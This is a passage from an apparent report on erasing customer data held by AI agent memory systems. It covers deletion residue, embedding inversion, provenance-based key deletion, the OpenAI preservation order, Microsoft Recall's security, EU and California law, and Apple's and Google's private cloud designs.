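| Key facts, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 22% | 0% |

The control column shows that only about 20% of the codes were recoverable from the summarised stores to begin with. Deleting the original text left that share essentially unchanged, so the remaining 20% does not mean that deletion works four times out of five.

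The deletion tests found no failures in 50 chat histories, but even if these were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The deletion procedure was also given the exact string to remove. A company can't find every trace of a hospital stay by searching for an exact string, because a summary might contain only "unwell in March" or "medical reasons". The test counted only exact repetitions, so it would have missed such paraphrases, and it did not check for remnants in embeddings or caches.

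*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found a larger residue. It compared an agent that had seen a secret before the source record was deleted with an otherwise identical agent that had never seen it. One direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in 68% of cases in one set and 64% in another, while the second agent never produced it. The summaries in this test copied the original text word for word, which made recovery easy, so the rates don't predict what a real summariser would leave.

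In their other experiment, which bears more directly on paraphrase, the researchers stored the three parts of a code in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. No record contained the whole code, so a search for it would have found nothing to delete. Three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

### Recovering text from a deleted embedding

An embedding can remain stored after its text is deleted because of how many databases search. They link each embedding to its nearest neighbours in a graph and follow the links towards a match. Removing an embedding could break paths through the graph, so the software often only marks it as deleted and skips it in results.

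In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into ChromaDB, a popular database of this kind, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. The database no longer returned those entries, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, from the index file on disk. One index type in FAISS, a widely used search library, offered no way to delete entries. The evidence for a third product, Weaviate, is indirect. Its files grew after the deletion, when they might have shrunk.

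The researchers next tried to turn deleted embeddings back into text. From 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses based on similar material, so they also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered identifying information from nine of them. Results depended heavily on the kind of text. The method recovered every patient's age and sex from one set of synthetic health records, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand.

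Ana's key fact is a short sentence in everyday English, which is closer to the short health questions Elaasar and Lopes tested, 47.4% of which they recovered exactly. The rate depended heavily on the embedding model, falling to 31.6% for a Mistral model and 14.8% for an older open model. Rewording general prompts lowered the rate for OpenAI's model from 24.5% to 19.8%, so familiar phrasing may help the attacker. These rates count only exact matches, and a reconstruction with one wrong word could still reveal the hospital.

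Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined attacker could manage. Newer methods need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction model that an attacker trains once and can then use on embedding models created later. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports on Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, only the ability to query the embedding model. A company that deletes Ana's text but leaves the embedding on disk has not erased the information.

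### Recording where each memory came from

To delete derived copies, the company has to know which ones exist. A search for "hospital" will miss the entry "unwell in March". A record of each memory's origins, known as provenance, would let the company find it.

Ohrimenko gives a precise definition. Let *m* be a message, and let the context of a later message *m′* be everything the model saw when it wrote *m′*. The set of messages that depend on *m* is then

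Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ whose context included m

A deletion is correct if it removes everything in Dep(m) and nothing else. In the Paris example, the set includes a later reply that never names the city but makes it obvious. The definition is deliberately strict, because it counts a message as dependent even if the earlier content available to the model did not affect it. But it is looser than Article 17 in requiring only that the model can no longer access the messages. A system that kept hidden copies on a disk would meet Ohrimenko's definition, but those copies are still personal data.

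Ameur and colleagues close that gap with encryption. Their system, Linera, computes the key for each memory from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. If the system destroys the key to Ana's April message, nobody can compute the keys to the summary and profile drawn from it, so those become unreadable too. This works even on backups that the company can't edit. The researchers planted 71 secrets, had a model write memories about them, and then gave an attacker every file and all current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had a separate key and only the original item's key was destroyed, and none with Linera.

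The protection can destroy a great deal of harmless memory. If the model saw *f* messages, directly or through earlier summaries, when it wrote a memory, and the company later deletes a random share *p* of all messages, that memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary that draws on 100 messages has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving. A fact drawn from four messages has a 96% chance. The measured losses were close to these estimates. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and read older summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Working from four messages also produced better answers. Rewriting lost memories from the surviving messages restored answer quality in both set-ups.

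Recording fewer origins may save resources, but when the researchers kept only the three source items most similar to each memory, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets leaked from the session summaries. Even complete provenance can miss information that Ana repeated. If she mentioned the hospital in April and again in June, deleting the April message and everything derived from it leaves the June message in place, so the company also needs to search by content.

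### Deleting Ana's record copy by copy

Ana has asked the company to delete everything, which is easier than deleting one fact. If the company keeps a separate store for each customer, it can erase all of hers, or destroy the store's only decryption key, without working out which memory came from which message. It still needs provenance records for copies outside that store, and for any customer who wants to delete the memory of the hospital but keep the one about evening calls.

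| Copy | What the system must have recorded | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Customer and session numbers | Deletes it, unless a real dispute requires it |
| Key fact | The messages the model saw when it wrote the fact | Deletes it |
| Summary or profile | Those messages and any older memories in the prompt | Deletes it, or rewrites it after a partial request |
| Embedding | The text it represents and the index that holds it | Removes it and rebuilds that part of the index, or destroys its key |
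| Earlier versions | Where the memory software keeps its change history | Clears the history as well |
| Log line | Customer and session numbers for every call to the model | Deletes the content and keeps only what security requires |
| Prediction about payment | The memories the model used | Deletes it in Valencia; in Sacramento, may be able to keep it |
| Copies held by suppliers and tools | What went to whom, and when | Sends notices and tracks the replies |
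| Backup | Its date and the deletions made since | Repeats those deletions if it restores the backup |
| Shared lesson | The cases behind it | Checks whether it still points to Ana |

Deleted text can survive in a memory store's change history, which is easy to overlook. When Ameur and colleagues deleted three memories through Mem0's own function, no live memory mentioned the planted secrets any more, but all three secrets remained in Mem0's files. These included a history database where the software writes the text of a memory when it deletes it. In a longer run, Mem0 deleted 20 memories and six secrets survived in that database. A company that tests only its agent's responses after a deletion would miss them.

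Deleting Ana's data from logs is harder, because the company has reasons to keep some of them and the billing team may not control the log of a shared language model. If every call is logged with a customer number, the company can find Ana's entries. Otherwise, somebody has to search the text and will probably miss a prompt that mentions "the customer's illness" without naming her.

Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. Lin and colleagues point out that restoring useful memory may conflict with an erasure request made after the backup. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* proposes deleting data from active systems at once and from backups when somebody restores them. That fits California's rule well. The GDPR gives backups no such grace period, so in Valencia the company should also overwrite them on a short cycle or make Ana's part unreadable by destroying its encryption key. In both places,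 the company needs a list of completed deletions that survives the restoration. The list should contain only identifiers, because an entry such as "hospital stay, deleted in September" would retain some of the deleted information.

Deletion at suppliers takes longer because requests fail and have to be repeated. Navaie recommends sending the customer a receipt only after every downstream system has confirmed the deletion. The company may have to answer Ana before then. If so, it should tell her which confirmations are missing. If the company has trained a model on her transcript, erasing these copies won't change the model. Whether the model itself contains personal data is a separate question. Withdrawing a lesson that other agents already use is difficult for other reasons.

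The company's tests with a fictional customer should also cover deletion. After the deletion, staff should search the files, question the agent, and read its full answers. Saleh and colleagues found that one model's official recovery score was zero because its replies didn't match the expected format, although 77 of the 104 contained the secret.

### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

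A court can stop a company from deleting records. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. They feared that users who had obtained articles this way would delete their chats. The order expressly covered data that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request or to comply with privacy law. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

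According to OpenAI's public statement on the case, the order covered people using ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most businesses using its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order, it moved them to a separate system, which it said only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

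The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI then returned to its 30-day deletion practice. It still had to keep logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified, as well as the data it had already preserved, which it described as limited data from April to September 2025. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still have been stored after October.

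In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI said the chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024. They appear to be chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, so the publishers' main sample did not depend on the mass preservation of deleted chats.

If a European user had demanded erasure during those months, OpenAI could not have relied on the GDPR's exception for legal obligations, which covers only obligations under EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't create one. The exception for legal claims is more promising, because OpenAI was defending a lawsuit and Article 17 doesn't limit the exception to European courts. Article 9 has a matching exception for health data. But the data must be necessary for the claim, and that is difficult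 to argue for every deleted chat of every affected user, when most of them had presumably never asked for a newspaper article.

The publishers reasonably argued that nobody could know which deleted chats mattered before examining them, and that deletion can't be reversed. That supports a short hold while the parties agree on a sample, but it supports a hold of more than four months much less well, particularly since a sample of retained chats later served as evidence. Article 48 of the GDPR, which restricts the recognition of foreign orders to transfer or disclose personal data, would become relevant if OpenAI had to hand over European users' chats. It doesn't clearly apply to an order that only requires a company to keep them.

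California residents had weaker grounds to object, because the CCPA exempts information that a business needs to comply with a legal obligation, and the duties it imposes do not restrict compliance with federal law.

Ana's telecom company could receive a similar order in a dispute over its own agent. It should then ask the court to limit the hold to relevant customers and dates. It should also move the held records where the agent can't access them and tell Ana which part of her request it can't yet fulfil. The order couldn't recover a record of a hospital stay if the agent had never saved one. Similarly, the order against OpenAI didn't cover businesses with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve.

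## Microsoft Recall and storage on the user's own device

If the telecom company had kept the agent's memories of Ana only on her phone, it would have no copy that a court could order it to preserve. Microsoft has tried this kind of storage with Recall, a Windows 11 feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and lets the user search them in ordinary language. Although Recall isn't a customer-service agent, its memory store has similar parts, including text, embeddings and timestamps, and security researchers have tested it repeatedly.

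### The first design and its replacement

In the version of Recall that Microsoft announced in May 2024, software on the PC read the text in each snapshot and saved it in an ordinary, unencrypted database. Willison (2024) observed that malware could now find a huge amount of valuable data in a single file, and quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had tested Recall with an off-the-shelf infostealer, a type of malware that collects data and sends it to an attacker. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then it had taken the Recall data.

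Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall to demonstrate the weakness, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. On 13 June 2024, Microsoft restricted Recall to members of its Windows Insider testing programme. It released a redesigned version to the public in April 2025, but only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip and extra security hardware. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. A telecom company that wanted comparable protection would face a similar limit, because it can't choose its customers' phones.

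### How the redesigned store works

Recall now stays off until the user turns it on. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that Windows encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. A security chip called the Trusted Platform Module protects the keys, which are tied to one user's sign-in. The chip can't release them unless the computer has started up securely. Windows also encrypts the embeddings, because they may refer to private information in the snapshots.

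The keys work only inside an enclave, a part of the computer's memory isolated by a layer of software beneath Windows. Even an administrator, or malware that controls the core of Windows, should be unable to read it. To search, the user confirms her identity with her face or fingerprint through Windows Hello, the sign-in system. Software in the enclave then briefly decrypts what it needs, runs the search and passes the results to the Recall window. Her authorisation expires after a time, and limits on the number of requests are meant to slow down a program that tries to copy everything. The window is outside the enclave, and Microsoft's design treats it as untrusted, but it must still receive decrypted results so that the user can see them.

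Filters are supposed to keep some material out. The user can exclude particular apps and websites, and a classifier on the PC looks for passwords, national ID numbers, card numbers and similar details. Microsoft acknowledges in *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* that the website filter works only in four named browsers and only for the page in the foreground. A filtered site's name can still appear in a list of tabs, and its posts can appear inside other pages. Ana's sentence about the hospital has no recognisable format, as a card number does, so the classifier would probably let it through.

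Users can delete a single snapshot, all snapshots from a chosen period, all those from one app or website, or the whole collection. They can also set how long Windows keeps snapshots. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Windows automatically deletes the oldest ones when the collection reaches its size limit. Because each snapshot has its own key, Windows could make deletion thorough by also destroying the key.

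That protection doesn't cover data exported from Recall. People in the European Economic Area can export snapshots from the past 7 days, the past 30 days or the whole history, and can also export new ones continuously. Microsoft's *Export Recall snapshots* explains that Windows encrypts the exported files, and that any app the user gives the export code to can decrypt them into ordinary images. Resetting Recall doesn't delete the exported files or copies that another company has saved. On computers managed by an employer, users can export snapshots only if the administrator allows it, according to Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*.

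### What independent tests found

In December 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* tested the sensitive-information filter in the preview version. Recall saved a card number and a password typed into Notepad, a Social Security number in a PDF loan application, and card details in a home-made web form that explicitly asked for them. It left out the card details on the payment pages of two online shops. The tester chose these five situations to probe the filter, and Microsoft has had time to improve it, so the three failures do not give an error rate. They are still informative because a chat with a support agent looks more like a page of notes, where the filter failed, than a shop's payment page, where it worked.

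The tester also opened Recall with a four-digit PIN and viewed the snapshots from another computer through TeamViewer, a remote access program. Microsoft allows a PIN after Recall has been set up so that a broken biometric sensor doesn't lock the user out. A flatmate who knows the PIN can therefore read whatever Recall has saved.

In 2026, Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which obtains decrypted snapshots without breaking Recall's encryption. It waits for the user to sign in to Recall, inserts its own code into the program that displays the timeline, and requests snapshots through Recall's normal channels. The tool must run under the user's account but doesn't need administrator rights. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that its access can last long after the user stops using Recall. Even without a sign-in, the tool could fetch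 the latest snapshots and some metadata, and delete the entire database.

Hagenah reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. The company closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". A spokesman added that the time limit and the restrictions on requests reduce the effect of malicious queries.

Microsoft's argument is reasonable, because malware running under the user's account can do a great deal of harm without Recall, such as copying documents or taking screenshots. But those screenshots would begin on the day of the infection, whereas Recall's go back as far as the user has kept them. Microsoft also wrote in 2024 that Recall's design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, as Hagenah's tool does.

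| Who wants the snapshots | What is in the way | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Windows doesn't send them | Rests on Microsoft's account of its own software |
| Another user of the same PC | Keys tied to one person's sign-in | Hagenah describes the encryption as sound |
| Somebody who knows the PIN | Nothing further | Tom's Hardware got in, even remotely |
| Malware under the user's account | Time limits and limits on requests | Hagenah's tool extracted decrypted snapshots |

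Recall's future is uncertain. Journalists reported in January 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking it, and Microsoft's support page still calls it a preview. In October, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) described a test app that saves only what the user selects. People would have to install it separately, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. However, the app can use AI models in the cloud, and it includes a connection that could let other companies' AI tools read the saved items. Microsoft has not announced the app or said that it will replace Recall.

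Collecting less data and storing it locally are separate choices. Recall records nearly everything and keeps it on the PC, while the test app would record much less but might send it elsewhere.

### What the company no longer holds, and what stays on the device

If a telecom company keeps an AI agent's memories of a million customers on its servers, one break-in can expose them all. If the memories are on the customers' phones, an attacker has to go after the phones individually or corrupt an app update that reaches all of them. The company also can't hand over, sell or train a model on data it doesn't have. General Motors, for example, sold driving data from its customers' cars, which it couldn't have done if the data had stayed in the cars.

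These benefits last only while the app sends no data back to the company, and a developer can easily make it send some by accident. Microsoft says that Windows may send diagnostic data, depending on the user's settings, and that feedback about Recall includes any screenshots the user attaches. If the telecom company's app included the agent's last prompt in a crash report, the company would receive information about Ana's hospital stay.

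The risks are somewhat different on a phone. Phone systems usually isolate apps from each other more strictly than Windows isolates ordinary programs, so Hagenah's method wouldn't work unchanged against the telecom app. Malware could still exploit a flaw in the phone's software, or read Ana's screen if she were tricked into allowing it. Anyone with her passcode could probably open the app.

Unless the developer excludes an app's data from backups, phones commonly copy it to their maker's cloud, which creates a central copy at another company. If the developer does exclude the memory store, the user loses it when she loses her phone.

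Local storage does little to protect other people whose information Recall captures. If Ana has opted in, Recall saves Luis's messages when they appear on her screen, whether or not he has agreed. Microsoft says that searches can, without facial recognition, return results that identify people from contextual clues in an image or that relate to the emotions they appear to show. The messaging app Signal, the Brave browser and the AdGuard blocker have added features that stop Recall from capturing the screen.

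Recall is also a risk on the telecom company's own computers. If it ran on a call-centre employee's PC, it would store screenshots of customers' files, and the company's deletion procedures might miss these copies. In April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's security office strongly urged administrators to disable Recall on the university's Windows systems.

### The household exemption and its limits

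The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, give private correspondence and address books as examples. Ana can therefore keep snapshots that contain Luis's messages without a legal basis, and she doesn't have to answer if he asks her to delete them.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it refused to apply the equivalent rule in an earlier law to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on an open website. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner could not rely on that rule because his security camera also filmed the public street. *Ryneš* seems a weak basis for arguing that Recall goes beyond the household whenever it captures other people's messages, because Luis chose to send his to Ana, while the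 people in the street had no dealings with the homeowner. Ana would lose the exemption for any snapshots she posted publicly or made while doing freelance work.

According to the recitals, the GDPR's household exemption doesn't extend to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. That leaves open whether a company that never receives the data is a controller.

### Can a company be a controller of data it never receives?

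The argument that a company can be the controller of data it doesn't hold rests on the GDPR's definition of a controller, which doesn't require the company to have a copy. In 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that the operator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility for data about visitors, although it received only anonymous statistics. A month later, the court ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes its members made while preaching from door to door, even without access to them. It reasoned similarly in 2024 about IAB Europe, an advertising industry body. On this reading, the telecom company is the controller if its app extracts facts about late payment and stores them on Ana's phone, in a form the company chose, for use in its own customer service.

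The opposing argument is that designing a product does not make a company the controller of what people store with it. In each of those cases, someone other than the person described obtained the data, and none concerned data that stayed on that person's own device. The recitals also mention product makers separately from controllers and only encourage them to consider data protection, which would be odd if design alone made them controllers.

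France's CNIL took a similar view in 2018 of fingerprint and face recognition on personal phones. It said the household exemption could apply if the owner freely chose to use the feature privately and the biometric data stayed encrypted on the phone, where outsiders could not access it.

For Recall, the opposing argument is stronger. The user turns Recall on for her own purposes, and she decides what to exclude and how long to keep the rest. The telecom company has a weaker case because Ana opened the app to settle a bill, and the company decided what its agent would remember and how the agent would use those memories with her. Its case would be stronger if she had turned the memory on herself, could edit it freely and could take it to another company's agent.

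Regulators have not settled the matter. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said in May 2024 that it was making enquiries with Microsoft about Recall's safeguards, which was not a finding that Microsoft is responsible for the snapshots. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on connected cars favour processing data inside the car and mention the household exemption. Under the guidelines, manufacturers must also build secure, privacy-protecting applications when they act as controllers or processors, but this leaves open when they have those roles.

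### The EU rule on storing and reading information on a device

The EU's ePrivacy Directive may also apply to the telecom company, even if it isn't a controller. Article 5(3), the rule behind cookie banners, generally requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. Consent isn't required for storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested, or for transmitting a communication. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule protects information on the device whether or not it is personal data.

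The company has a persuasive argument that its app gives nobody access to Ana's device when it reads its own file and sends nothing back. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 guidelines on the scope of Article 5(3) treat locally produced information as accessed once the software sends it over the network. But storage counts separately, and the guidelines include cases in which a company's software instructs the device to generate and save information. The company should therefore assume that it needs either consent or an exception for the memory file.

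The dates of the payment plan fit the exception for requested services if Ana uses the app to follow her plan. The hospital stay doesn't, because the app can display the plan without it. If she asked the agent to remember the stay, the exception would probably cover it, but if the company is a controller, it would still need her explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR. Recall fits the exception more easily, because a user who turns it on after a clear explanation has asked for a service that can't work without storing snapshots.

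In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the part of the rule that concerns personal data into the GDPR. Consent would remain the default, with added exceptions for a provider's own audience statistics and for security. People could refuse with a single click, and the company couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. The present rule applies to whoever stores or reads the information, but under the GDPR a company might try to argue that the rule doesn't cover it because it isn't a controller.

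The proposal is part of the wider package of amendments still under negotiation, so Article 5(3) continues to apply. The Commission proposed a regulation to replace it in 2017, but that regulation never became law, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the 2017 proposal.

### What "collects" means in California

Under the CCPA, which applies in Sacramento, most of the company's duties depend on whether it has collected Ana's information. The Act defines collecting as "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing" personal information by any means, including by observing a consumer's behaviour.

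All these verbs seem to describe information that reaches the business. If Ana's memories stay in a file that the company can't open, the company hasn't received or accessed them, and it is hard to say it has obtained them. The right to delete then wouldn't cover the file, so the company could tell Ana to delete it herself.

However, "gathering" doesn't have to mean sending data to a server, and the statute covers gathering "by any means". The app runs the company's code and follows its instructions. The definition of a business also includes a company on whose behalf someone else collects information. If local storage exempted an app from the law entirely, a company could build a detailed profile on each customer's phone and use it to decide which offers to display, without ever having to give notice.

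The narrower reading fits the wording better as long as nothing leaves the phone. If a model on the company's servers answered Ana in April, the company collected her sentence about the hospital when it received it, and saving the resulting memory only on her phone doesn't undo that. If the app also sent back a conclusion, such as "customer qualifies for deferral", the company would have collected that conclusion, even if the reasons stayed on the phone.

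### Who answers Ana's deletion request?

Suppose the agent's model runs entirely on Ana's phone and her remark about the hospital has never left it. In September she asks the company to delete everything.

| Copy | Who can erase it | Must the company act? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history and plan on its servers | The company | Yes, apart from what it may lawfully keep |
| Memories, embeddings and logs in the app | Ana, or the app when the company instructs it | Probably in Valencia, probably not in Sacramento |
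| Backup of the app in the phone maker's cloud | Ana | Arguably in Valencia, since the app let the backup include the memories |
| Crash report containing a memory | The company | Yes |
| Recall's pictures of a web chat on Ana's PC | Ana | No |

In Valencia, the company would be unwise to reply that it holds nothing about the hospital. If it is the controller, it must make erasure possible, most simply with a button in the app that also removes the embeddings and logs. When a customer asks by email or on a call, the company can explain where the button is or send the app an instruction to delete the store. An old phone in a drawer won't receive that instruction, so the company should tell Ana that it can't confirm the deletion on that phone and explain how she can delete the data herself. Because it is uncertain how the CCPA's term "collects" applies here, it makes sense to offer customers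 in Sacramento the same button.

The company could gain more control by keeping part of the decryption key on its own servers. If Ana lost her phone, the company could destroy that part and make the memories unreadable. But a company that can lock or destroy a customer's memory store will find it harder to argue that the customer alone is responsible for it.

Luis is less likely to get anything erased. Even if the company is the controller of the note that he drove Ana to the hospital, it can't search her phone for his name. Ana can, but under the household exemption she doesn't have to. The company could at least update the app so that it stops saving details about customers' relatives and deletes those already stored.

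## Apple's and Google's private cloud systems for data that leave the device

Keeping Ana's memories on her phone protects them only while the phone can answer her questions by itself. Suppose that in June she asks the telecom company's app whether she can pay late and whether a cheaper tariff would affect her payment plan. A small model on the phone can probably find the relevant memories, but it may not reason reliably about the plan, the tariff's terms and the rules on deferral together. If the app passes the question to a larger model on a server, it sends the relevant memories too, possibly including the sentence about the hospital.

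Apple and Google have each built a cloud system to process data that leave the device. Both systems use attestation, in which the server proves to the phone which software it runs. That software is supposed to delete the request after answering it. Both companies built these systems for their own assistants, not for telecom support agents, so the example below assumes that the telecom company's app could use one.

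### One request through Apple's system

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the system, explains that the phone builds a request from a prompt, the name of the model it needs and some settings. Software on the phone chooses what goes into the prompt. Ana's prompt might include her question, the dates of her plan and the memory "Customer missed the March payment because she was in hospital."

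Before sending anything, the phone checks the servers, which Apple calls nodes. Each node has a pair of keys, and the private one stays inside its security chip. The node presents an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that contains its public key and a fingerprint of its software. The fingerprint, or hash, changes if anybody alters even one character of the software. Apple lists the fingerprints of approved software in a public log, which is built so that outsiders would notice if Apple removed or changed an entry. The phone encrypts the request to a node only if

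the hardware's signature is valid, and H(software) is in the public log

where H computes the fingerprint. If an employee installed a version that copied prompts, its fingerprint would not be in the log and phones would refuse to use that node. Apple could add the altered version to the log, but researchers could then see that it existed.

The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of nodes can read it, and the machines that route it can't. A single-use credential shows that the request comes from a genuine device without revealing whose device it is. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators and warns that they could collude with Apple to identify a user and send that user's request to a compromised node.

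| Who handles Ana's request | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Relay | Her internet address, but not her question |
| Apple's routing machines | Which model she needs, but not her address or question |
| The node that answers | Her question and every memory sent with it, including the hospital stay |
| Apple's staff | Nothing she wrote, if the protections work |
| The telecom company | Nothing, unless its app sends the question or answer back |

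The node deletes the request after answering it. Apple's rule is that only the user may access the data, even during processing, and that no copy may remain in logs or debugging records. To support this rule, the node encrypts its disk with keys that it discards at every restart. It also allows only approved log fields to leave, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). According to a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes, Apple also left out the remote shell, the usual tool for controlling a server from a distance.

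Outsiders can inspect much of Apple's system. Willison singled out Apple's pledge to publish the software image of every version it puts into use. Researchers can run those images in a virtual machine, and Apple pays them for the flaws they find. But Apple gave itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging its fingerprint, so phones may send data to servers running a version that nobody outside Apple has examined.

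### How Google's system differs

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system in which other companies run the relays, anonymous tokens replace the user's identity, and servers discard the user's data when the session ends. The main difference in that first version is who checks the software.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group, done at Google's request. The reviewers explain that the phone comes with Google's public key. An internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that present a token from a second internal service, Borg Prime, which has examined their attestations. The phone therefore relies on Google's own check. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that user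 data could still be exposed if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". They thought this unavoidable, because the hardware has to work on readable text. Existing methods for computing on encrypted text are far too slow for a large model.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

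| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The phone, against a public log | Google's internal services at launch, with checks by the phone to follow |
| Hardware | Apple's own chips and, since June 2026, Intel processors and Nvidia chips at Google | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |
| Hiding the sender | Outside relays and single-use credentials | Outside relays and anonymous tokens |
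| Access by staff | No remote shell or debugging tools | No administrator access to user data, even in an emergency |
| After the answer | The node deletes the request | The server discards the data when the session ends, but Google plans a lasting memory |
| Open to outsiders | Software images, research tools and rewards | Software fingerprints and commissioned audits at launch, with more promised |

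Apple's system used to run only in Apple's data centers, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published in June 2026, says that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, now run on Google Cloud. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. At launch, the Google-hosted part lacked some of the protections, which Apple said it would phase in during a summer preview.

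### Which features use the systems, and which memories stay elsewhere

On Apple devices, the private cloud mainly serves Siri and the other Apple Intelligence features. Stan (2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*) counts five models in three tiers, which appear to be the device, Apple's servers and Google's servers. Apple added a notice in July for features that use Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). The new Siri may not be available to Ana in Valencia, since Pritchard (2026, *Gemini-Powered Siri*) reports that Apple has excluded the EU.

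Google started with narrower features on its Pixel phones. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy* lists Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries in the Recorder app. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when a feature has used Private AI Compute.

Neither system covers all the data an assistant can use. Chats and saved facts in the ordinary Gemini app are tied to the user's Google Account, and Google has warned in the app's privacy notice that human reviewers may read some chats. Apple keeps the encryption keys to iCloud Mail, contacts and calendars, even for users who choose its strongest encryption setting. If Siri finds Ana's hospital appointment in her iCloud calendar, the private cloud node deletes it within moments, but the entry stays in her calendar, where Apple can still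 access it.

Google plans to add memory to the protected system. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced the design on 23 September. As Pogorelec describes it, each user will have an encrypted store in the cloud, and only that user's devices will hold the keys. When a model has to use the store, a protected server will decrypt it briefly, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the store again. Google's examples of what the design could do, such as continuing a conversation on another device, are not yet products.

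### What reviewers and attackers have found

An early independent review, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), called Apple's design far better than many others. It also observed that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the system to answer requests and not to train models. A model trained on those requests would retain some information from them.

A member of Sentry's security team has since found a serious flaw in Apple's system. Somebody able to supply a node's start-up settings could place files on it with full privileges and redirect its operating data to another server. The attacker would more likely be an insider or an intruder in Apple's set-up process than a stranger on the internet. The researcher worked in Apple's virtual machine rather than on live nodes, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. Apple's published source code helped the researcher discover that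 one check that might have prevented the attack was an empty function.

The review of Google's system took 100 person-days. Its most relevant finding was that an attacker who compared the timing of messages entering and leaving the relay might, under certain conditions, identify who sent a request. The reviewers rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD platform that isolates the servers. Trail of Bits lists a separate September 2026 audit of the new memory.

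Evidence from other companies suggests that set-up mistakes are a more common danger than broken hardware. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) found 28 issues in a comparable system before its launch, eight of them high-severity. One was that a phone couldn't tell whether an attestation was recent. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says Meta fixed the flaws that undermined users' privacy, and warns that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

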